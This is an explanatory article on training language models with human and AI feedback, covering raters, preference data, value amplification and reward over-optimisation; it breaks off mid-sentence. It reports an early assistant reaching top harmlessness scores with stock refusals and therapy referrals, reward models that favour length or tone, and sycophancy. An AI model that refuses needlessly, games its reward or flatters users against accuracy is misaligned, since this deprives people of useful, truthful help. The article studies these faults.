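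At the start of training the two models are identical, so the predicted probability is 0.5 for every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still gets wrong change it more. When the researchers removed that weighting, the model could degenerate into nonsense. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training may lower the probability of both, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater has compared.

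In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and short dialogues. It is also much simpler to run, which helps explain why open projects such as Olmo 3 use it. But ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs of answers, whereas a reward model can score new answers as the language model changes.

### Reddit summaries and InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the whole procedure convincingly on a large language model. They used posts from Reddit, where users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept about 123,000 such posts, fine-tuned models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the summaries, and then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries from hired raters.

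Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users, 43% of the time. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for some of the gain, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons. Imitation trains a model to reproduce careless summaries along with good ones, while training on comparisons allowed the models to do better than the people they had copied. The study does not show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time, because the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations.

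InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The final training runs for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

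The results on toxicity were much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues prompted the models with the half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues had collected from the web. When the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it had no advantage. When the prompt asked for toxic text, its outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's.

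OpenAI's priorities probably explain this pattern. The training data favoured helpfulness, so raters had reason to prefer an answer that followed an instruction, even an unpleasant one. In the insult example, the reward for an insult depends on the prompt and can be positive if the user asked for one. The results are therefore poor evidence that feedback cannot reduce toxicity, but they do show that training will reduce a fault only if raters judge it to be contrary to the developer's wishes.

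Feedback training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. Increasing the KL penalty did not fully fix this. Mixing next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better, and raters liked the resulting answers about as much. So OpenAI trained the released version of InstructGPT on web text and raters' judgements at the same time, although these are usually described as separate stages.

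### Why the judging has to continue

A reward model learns from answers that the language model gave before being trained with it. As training changes those answers, the reward model scores text unlike what its raters saw, and its scores become less reliable. A rising score is then weak evidence that the answers are improving, so people have to compare the new answers to check.

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models against the same reward model with stronger and weaker KL penalties. Raters liked the summaries better after light training but less after heavier training, even though the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually summaries with higher scores were worse.

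Bai and colleagues found a milder version in dialogue. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained the assistant against only one. The two reward models gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples the scores began to diverge, with the reward model used in training giving the higher ones. The researchers note that this test can miss errors that both reward models share.

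For example, an earlier assistant from the same project recommended therapy or professional help whenever someone expressed the slightest displeasure. Crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful replies had chosen the *more* harmful reply in each pair, so their data showed what to avoid but little about how to reply thoughtfully. Training pushed the assistant's harmlessness scores to the top of the range in the data, which it could reach with a stock refusal.

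To fix this, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons on new answers. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare answers from newly trained assistants, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. Because feedback training makes a model's answers less varied, they deployed several versions at once to keep some diversity in the data.

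To check that weekly updates helped, the researchers trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons with the same settings. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's answers. The other learned from about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 comparisons of answers from a system that picked the best of several samples, and 15,000 of answers from the weekly assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The experiment supports collecting comparisons of better and more recent answers, but it can't isolate the effect of weekly updates because a third of the new mixture came from the best-of-several system.

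Judging also gets harder as the answers improve. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the earliest answers, 70% between answers from the best-of-several system, and 67% between answers from the weekly assistants. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so each round of comparisons is likely to teach the reward model less than the last.

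According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta also ran roughly weekly rounds for Llama 2 in 2023 and kept about 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models with only supervised fine-tuning, so its process was less thorough than its three-step diagram suggests. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow, which is a good reason to look for a cheaper judge.

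### AI judges and written principles

In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which people write principles and a language model applies them. In the first stage, the model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a principle, and rewrites them, and Anthropic fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers using a principle picked at random from a short list. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices, and the rest of the round proceeds as before. In the original experiment, AI judged which answers were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful.

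The mathematics of reweighting is the same whether people or an AI model judges the outputs, but human judgement enters at a different point. With an AI judge, a few people write principles that apply to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, instead of many people each judging a few hundred. The AI judge learned to interpret those principles from web text and earlier feedback. An odd interpretation of one principle could affect every comparison, whereas one rater's odd views affect only the comparisons that rater judges.

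AI judges have since become routine. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, with a method it calls deliberative alignment. In this method, a judge model with access to the written safety policies scores answers. Moonshot AI reported in July 2025 that its Kimi K2 model compares its own answers against written rubrics. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

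Some preference data involves no judge. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute took the preferred answers from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen model, assuming that the large model's answers would usually be better. Lambert describes pairs that developers build from automatic checks, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem.

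### What people still judge

People still write the principles and rubrics and judge some answers directly. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists human feedback alongside Constitutional AI. Experts seem to be taking over some of the work that general crowdworkers did. In October 2025, OpenAI said more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated answers from different models. Human effort makes sense here because a reply to someone in a crisis can sound kind and still be dangerous, and an AI judge may miss the danger too.

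Ordinary users also supply ratings. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew. It said the other signals included whether answers were correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's privacy terms allow it to train on conversations that users have rated. Clicks are easy to collect and come from people who wanted the answers, but they don't show why a user liked or disliked an answer, and most users never click.

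Companies also use such choices to test models. Arena, which runs a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests to businesses, according to Lambert. A company can use the results of such a test to choose which version to release, even if it never trains a model on them.

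None of these documents gives the proportions of human and AI judgements. Lambert notes that outsiders can read OpenAI's Model Spec and test the finished model, but cannot see the comparisons used to train it. If a model departs from its published principles, they cannot tell whether the judges misapplied those principles or the training failed to make the model follow their judgements.

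## Whose judgements a model learns, and how strongly

A reward model learns to predict the verdicts of particular people, and others might have judged differently. The developer picks the raters, writes their instructions and decides what to do when they disagree. How strongly the raters' opinions shape the finished model depends on which answers they compare and how the developer trains on the results.

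### Who the raters are and what they earn

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its own researchers. Steve Coyne, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), reports that the company tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors later answered a demographic survey. The largest groups among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at about 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%, and about three quarters were under 35. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so those comparisons had no other ratings to outweigh an unusual one.

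Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not screen them for agreement. When its researchers later judged some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If each rater picks the more popular answer with probability q, two raters agree with probability

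q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. On that assumption, about one verdict in six goes against the answer that most raters would choose. Some of those verdicts are careless, some reflect a different taste, and some come from a different reading of the instructions. An agreement rate cannot tell these apart.

Pay varies widely. The recruitment company Mercor said in 2025 that the specialists it supplies to AI companies earned more than $85 an hour on average. Some of the worst-paid work involves labelling toxic text rather than comparing answers. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. OpenAI wanted the labels for a classifier that would catch toxic text in ChatGPT's answers and could also help clean training data. The workers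 took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift.

People have to read a lot of toxic text to train a classifier that shields users from it. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama disputed the workload and the pay. It said the target was 70 passages a shift, workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and it offered counselling. It ended the work early, in February 2022. Four interviews cannot show how common such harm is. In 2024 a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, but he examined them for a lawsuit, and they had seen images and videos as well as text.

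### What PRISM shows about differences between people and countries

Most preference datasets include little information about the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that even an anonymous identifier for each rater is not reliably available. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is an exception. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries, paid them £9 an hour, and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater.

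Each participant completed a survey and then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

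Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about subjective qualities. They rated the importance of value alignment at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, so many people cared a lot about it and many hardly cared at all. The qualities they said they wanted in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. A developer who asked people for principles might therefore train a different model from one who asked the same people to rate answers.

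Participants' backgrounds had some effect on what they talked about, though every topic attracted a mixture of people. The models' ranking also varied with the raters' region, and some models moved several places. Companies that hired raters in different regions could therefore reach different conclusions about which model was best.

PRISM is much less informative about individual countries. Kirk and colleagues set a minimum of 300 people each for the British and American samples, which leaves at most 900 for the other 33 national studies, an average of about 27 per country. All the participants spoke English, and the full sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to answer in under 50 words, so the ratings of these answers may not apply to longer ones.

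### What raters' judgements are supposed to represent

Differences between raters matter only if raters are supposed to contribute something of their own, and Coyne argues that developers rarely say whether raters are meant to. He distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Raters in the first role apply the developer's preferences to more cases than it has time to judge. In the second, they tell the developer something it does not know about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, they decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, and the developer has reason to comply even when it disagrees.

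Suppose that raters have to say whether an answer is offensive. If they extend the developer's judgement, a rater who departs from company policy has made a mistake. If they provide evidence about public opinion, the same rater may have supplied exactly the information the developer was after. The role therefore affects almost every practical decision:

| Raters' role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
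|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits our policy? | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | As information to keep |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to write this? | As a dispute to settle fairly |

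By this account, InstructGPT was extension, since its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early work was closer to evidence, because it let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But neither project kept to one approach. OpenAI also asked candidate raters how well they could recognise speech that would offend various groups, which matters only if raters know something the developer doesn't. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its crowdworkers in a chat channel, which probably brought their judgements closer to its own.

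Vague instructions make this worse. If a developer asks only whether an answer is "harmless", one rater may apply what she thinks is company policy, another her own conscience, and a third her neighbours' standards. The reward model then learns a mixture of the three. Coyne also warns that a company may appear to share responsibility by describing its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public, while it keeps control of the results.

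Coyne's examples of authority are weaker than his other examples. One is "jury learning", a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that predicts how a chosen panel of people would label a comment. But whoever runs the system chooses the panel, and so still makes the real decision. Raters would have authority in his sense only if a developer bound itself to accept their verdicts, and no leading developer appears to have done so.

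Coyne recommends separate sets of raters for separate qualities, such as medical experts for drug doses and a representative sample for offensiveness. This seems sensible, and companies already hire specialists for some subjects. But it costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts when two conflict.

### Whether raters have settled preferences

All three roles depend on the rater having a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. These people had no opinion on the subject and answered only because someone had asked.

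To look for this in feedback data, the researchers searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. Of 683 pairs of ratings, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which the researchers counted as inconsistent. They did the same for similar requests in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a model were, and found that 36% of the pairs were inconsistent.

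In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to raters having no preference. One person, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences raters formed on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

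This shows that the scores are noisy, but it is weaker evidence of noise in training. RLHF usually relies on which answer a rater prefers, and scores can shift without changing that preference. PRISM's participants also rated answers shown side by side, so the same greeting might have scored higher next to poor answers than next to better ones. And how people rate a greeting reveals little about their values.

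The results from PluriHarms are more worrying because they concern safety. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and a score of 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests that meant the same, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though there were only three such pairs of requests.

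When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the requests. People rated requests rather than answers, so this figure is more relevant to what a model should refuse than to which of two answers is better. The paper's main text shows that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but if the two halves are of equal size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

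The stricter verdicts aren't clearly better. A rater who gives every request 100 never contradicts himself, so some of the link between consistency and strictness may come from people who always push the slider to the end. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They did find that age, politics and personality barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer cannot fix the problem by avoiding one type of person. The developer could show raters a few items twice and give less weight to verdicts that change. But this would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because each could be consistent.

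### Why example answers often matter more than verdicts

Even raters with firm opinions may have little influence on the positions a model takes. Bhatia and colleagues measured those positions repeatedly during post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set most of them, and set them early. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration neared its peak after 9% of the training steps.

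The models' positions followed the example answers. On the topics studied, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. WildChat's cautious answers came from GPT-3.5, so they may also reflect some of its raters' preferences.

The researchers next trained on comparisons from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's crowdworkers, using the algorithms PPO, DPO and SimPO (which resembles DPO but has no reference model). After training on UltraFeedback, the share of neutral answers on abortion fell by 0.05 to 0.13. They call such changes minimal, which is fair in comparison with the changes from SFT, although answers on climate change shifted more.

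The likely reason is that the compared answers seldom differ in position. Someone who picks the better written of two neutral answers about abortion teaches the model only about writing. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained on these pairs, preferring the supportive answer in one run and the opposing answer in another.

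DPO now changed the models' positions substantially. It strengthened a position the model already tended to take, but moved the model only partway towards one it seldom took. SimPO had a smaller effect. PPO left the small Llama's support for immigration almost unchanged (0.00 in one run and −0.02 in the other), probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to where it started. With a weaker penalty, PPO moved the model further.

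These were small models trained on public data. The researchers cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues as a sign that the pattern is wider. The post reports that SFT also accounts for much of Gemini's safety behaviour.

### What happens to a majority opinion

Supervised examples and comparisons can both contain opinions, and some opinions will be more common than others. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated Americans. They could not see OpenAI's data, so they could not tell whether the models had copied an imbalance in it or enlarged one.

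In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the imbalance themselves. They took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, the collection of American opinion surveys that Santurkar's team built, and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. Then they built eleven mixtures of training data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

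They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and OLMo) in five ways: with SFT alone, or with the addition of DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. In each case, only the last stage used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

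Two scores summarise the results. The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match group 1, leaving out answers that match neither group:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives group 1's and group 2's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score compares agreement with p, the share of the training data that reflects group 1's opinion:

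amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

For example, when Democratic answers made up 60% of the SFT data, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72, or about 72 Democratic answers and 28 Republican ones per 100 questions. The amplification score is the difference, 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When Democratic answers made up only 40% of the data, agreement was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 toward Republican answers.

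The table gives amplification averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. "Covered" questions appeared in the training data with different wording, and "new" questions did not appear at all.

| Training path | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
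| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority, but usually by less than the data did. A developer whose examples favour one party should therefore expect the strongest effect on the issues the examples discuss and a weaker one elsewhere.

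Amplification after SFT is surprising, because the SFT loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its data. Part of it comes from the scoring, since Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 would match a 60% mixture perfectly, but its top answer would always be Democratic. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification persisted but shrank, and it shrank most for SFT. Users would still see the effect in any product that always picks the most likely answer.

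Amplification largely disappeared when the researchers trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models still learned the majority's leaning, but agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture. It is unclear why this happens. GPT-5.4 wrote the example reasoning to fit answers chosen in advance, so the examples may not resemble the reasoning that a model develops for itself.

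### Why DPO preserves a leaning

Liu and colleagues also tested whether more training could remove a leaning. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one again on different mixtures of data. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every copy to about 0.5. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started.

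The DPO loss accounts for this difference. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, Democratic and Republican, and that the Democratic one is preferred in a share p of the training pairs. The loss is lowest when DPO's predicted probability of a Democratic preference equals p. Solving for the trained model gives

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where the odds are the probability of the Democratic answer divided by the probability of the Republican one, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. If the data is balanced, p / (1 − p) is 1 and the odds stay as they were. The SFT loss doesn't depend on where the model began.

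The same formula shows how much a small majority could matter. These are the probabilities of a Democratic answer after complete training with β at 0.1, the value in the experiments:

| Pairs that prefer the Democratic answer | Odds multiply by | Model that started at 50% | Model that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 60% | 58 | 98% | 37% |
| 70% | 4,800 | 99.98% | 98% |

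Real training stops well short of this. After balanced SFT followed by DPO with 60% Democratic preferences, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.75. But the formula correctly predicts that training amplifies a majority preference, and that a stronger initial leaning takes a larger opposing majority to remove. RLHF with a reward model and a KL penalty has the same solution, so it should show the same tendency.

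GRPO preserved some leanings for a different reason. If a model gives the same answer in all eight of its attempts, they all get nearly the same score, so training has little basis for reinforcing one over another. When GRPO followed DPO, between four and eight of the eleven copies of each model could not return to 0.5 under any mixture.

Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily their answers change. An instruction to ignore the question and give the other group's answer changed 33% of the relevant answers in Llama models whose first round of SFT had been balanced. In models whose first round had favoured one party, it changed only 5% to 7%, even if later training had altered their leaning. However, further training undid altered leanings more easily than original ones. In OLMo models, training on 40 examples of the opposing group's answers changed 64% of the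 relevant answers when the original leaning had already been altered, and 26% when it had not.

A leaning can also spread to other models. The researchers had the trained Llama models answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models tended to lean the same way as the model that wrote the answers, although the fine-tuning data contained no opinion questions. Alex Cloud and colleagues had found in 2025 that such hidden transfer failed between models built on different base models, so the result needs replication. If it holds, raters' judgements may influence models whose developers never saw them.

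### How the two studies fit together

Bhatia and colleagues found that comparisons barely changed a model's positions, while Liu and colleagues found that they could enlarge a majority considerably. The results differ because every DPO pair in Liu's later study set one group's answer against the other's, so each verdict favoured one opinion over another. Most pairs in standard datasets don't contain opposing opinions. When Bhatia's team built pairs that did, DPO changed their models too.

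Preference training therefore changes a model's values when the compared answers differ in values and the algorithm allows the model to change. PPO limits that change, which is why it had so little effect even when the paired answers expressed opposing values.

This makes the choice of answers as important as the choice of raters. A company could show two equally cautious replies to a perfectly representative panel and learn nothing about the panel's politics. It could also introduce a slant by accident if the better-written answers in its data favoured one side, because raters would choose those answers for their prose and training would reinforce the opinion as well.

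Neither study reproduces commercial post-training. Liu's models answered multiple-choice questions, and the two groups often had similar spreads of opinion even though their most common answers differed. Adding general training data did not remove amplification, but the amounts added were far smaller than a leading company would use.

### One standard or several

If a modest majority among raters can become a much larger one in a model's answers, minority opinions may almost vanish. For some questions, that would be good. The correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on the user's politics, and a model should not give 40% of people the wrong dose because 40% of raters chose it. A common standard also makes sense when other people would bear the harm. People who live near a reactor should be protected from sabotage, even if the user sincerely believes the sabotage is right.

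A common standard is also easier to check, because outsiders can test one model against one published policy but could not test millions of personal versions. Coyne adds that when raters merely extend the developer's judgement, the developer clearly remains responsible. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, some apparent diversity is only noise or confusion about the question, and a developer who tailored a model to it would be fitting the model to mistakes.

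The case for several standards is strongest where reasonable people disagree and no fact settles the matter. On abortion, for example, a single standard gives a company's employees, or a few dozen young contractors, influence over what very many people read. Averaging the judgements of more raters doesn't solve this, because the average can still hide a minority view and training may then amplify the majority view.

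Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three alternatives in 2024. A model could present the range of reasonable views in one answer, adopt a particular view when a user asks for it, or vary its answers in proportion to opinion in a population. The third would be hard to combine with the methods described here, because preference training tends to concentrate a model's answers on the one most raters prefer. It would also be odd for users, who might get opposite advice on consecutive days.

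There is little evidence for full personalisation. PRISM's participants were divided on whether value alignment mattered to them, and a model that learns what each user approves of may learn to flatter. Presenting several views seems safer for contested questions.

Some companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a small experimental model on the result. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept, so in Coyne's terms the public supplied evidence but had no authority.

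Coyne's proposal to divide questions by type is more convincing than applying one answer everywhere. But people will also disagree about which type a question belongs to. Coyne's own example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but still thinks representative raters should decide whether the model gives it. If a majority of them preferred refusal, the model would withhold a true answer.

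## When raters' approval departs from good behaviour

Training on human feedback makes a model better at producing answers its raters approve of. Raters mostly approve of good answers, which is why the method works. But they also approve of some bad ones, and training reinforces those just as strongly.

### Three ways to reward a bad answer

Suppose a user asks for the best month to visit Australia's capital, Sydney. One answer recommends October without mentioning the mistake. Another points out that the capital is Canberra and then covers both cities. A developer would want training to favour the second answer, but training can fail to do so in three ways.

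Raters may prefer an answer that leaves a misconception uncorrected, because they share the misconception or find the correction pedantic. A reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will then give the worse answer the higher score.

Or the raters may prefer the correction, but the reward model may learn to reward the wrong feature of it. Corrections take more words, so length may predict the raters' verdicts nearly as well as accuracy does. The reward model may then give high scores to any long answer.

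Finally, training the assistant against those scores can exploit the misreading. The assistant's answers get longer until they are unlike any the raters compared, and a rambling answer that still calls Sydney the capital may score very well, though no rater approved of one like it.

These faults can look alike in a finished assistant. A developer can separate them by showing raters the answers the reward model scores highest. If the raters dislike those answers, the reward model doesn't match their preferences, and new comparisons should help. If the raters like the answers but a fact-check finds them wrong, the fault is in the raters' judgement, and more comparisons from the same people would reinforce the mistake.

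### How unintended features enter the score

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured which features of a text raise its reward. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had published with its crowdworkers' verdicts, and a public OpenAssistant reward model trained on those verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. The verdicts were supposed to teach the model two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the researchers call spoiler features, included eloquence and a positive tone.

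The researchers then fitted a regression:

reward = baseline for the pair + sum of the effects of the features present

A harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than an otherwise similar harmful one, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. An eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than a plain one, so eloquence could offset about 39% of the penalty for being harmful. Training on the verdicts had still improved the reward model. In an earlier version, trained only on other datasets, eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points and harmlessness lowered it by 0.85.

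A regression can't show whether the reward model misrepresents the crowdworkers' preferences, because they may have liked eloquence themselves. For a more direct test, Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the crowdworkers fell from 74% of the pairs to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the answer the crowdworkers had rejected rose by 13% when the preferred answer lost its positive tone, and by 12% when the rejected answer gained one. These effects are small, and the crowdworkers never judged the rewritten versions, so a positive tone might have swayed them too.

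Before the rewriting, the reward model gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. It had judged 8% of the pairs correctly before that training and incorrectly afterwards. Not all of the 26% should be counted as misreading, because GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs, so many verdicts were probably close to random. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo did see a difference, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the crowdworkers only 34% of the time. Some of the crowdworkers' verdicts on these pairs may be mistakes, though the two language models could also share a bias.

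Length is probably the best-known unintended feature. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer, and got most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had produced in their tests. The result also casts doubt on the tests, because their judges evidently favoured long answers too.

### Why the score can rise while quality falls

Training favours the answers that the reward model scores highest, and those are disproportionately the ones it overrates. A reward model that scores even one answer in a thousand wrongly can therefore do damage, though it would do little if training picked answers at random.

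Imagine a reward model that is right about nearly every answer. True quality varies around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the score normally equals the quality. But one answer in a thousand contains some trick that earns a score of 10, although its quality is −2. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, these are the average results:

| Answers sampled | Score of the chosen answer | True quality |
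|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

The trick turns up in only 1% of batches of 10 answers, so choosing by score works well. In batches of 1,000, it turns up 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears. Someone watching only the score would see steady improvement throughout.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found this pattern in a large set of experiments at OpenAI in 2022. People could not have judged the answers from so many training runs, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and defined true quality as its score. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the large one had labelled, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

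They found that simple formulas fitted the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. Then

choosing the best of several samples: true quality = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results before the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping earlier.

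These experiments treated the large reward model's scores as correct, so they cannot show what happens when raters themselves are wrong. The judge was also artificial, but Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall when people judged summaries. Stopping training early and collecting new comparisons limit this kind of damage, but neither helps if raters approve of the faulty behaviour.

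### Agreement that people like

Sycophancy is a fault that people often like: agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the standard early study of it in 2023. They found it in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. They also analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

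That study left open how a preference for agreement turns into a more sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions mathematically. Training with a light touch makes a model agree more with a false belief if, among the answers the starting model would give, the agreeing ones have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that happens when the average of

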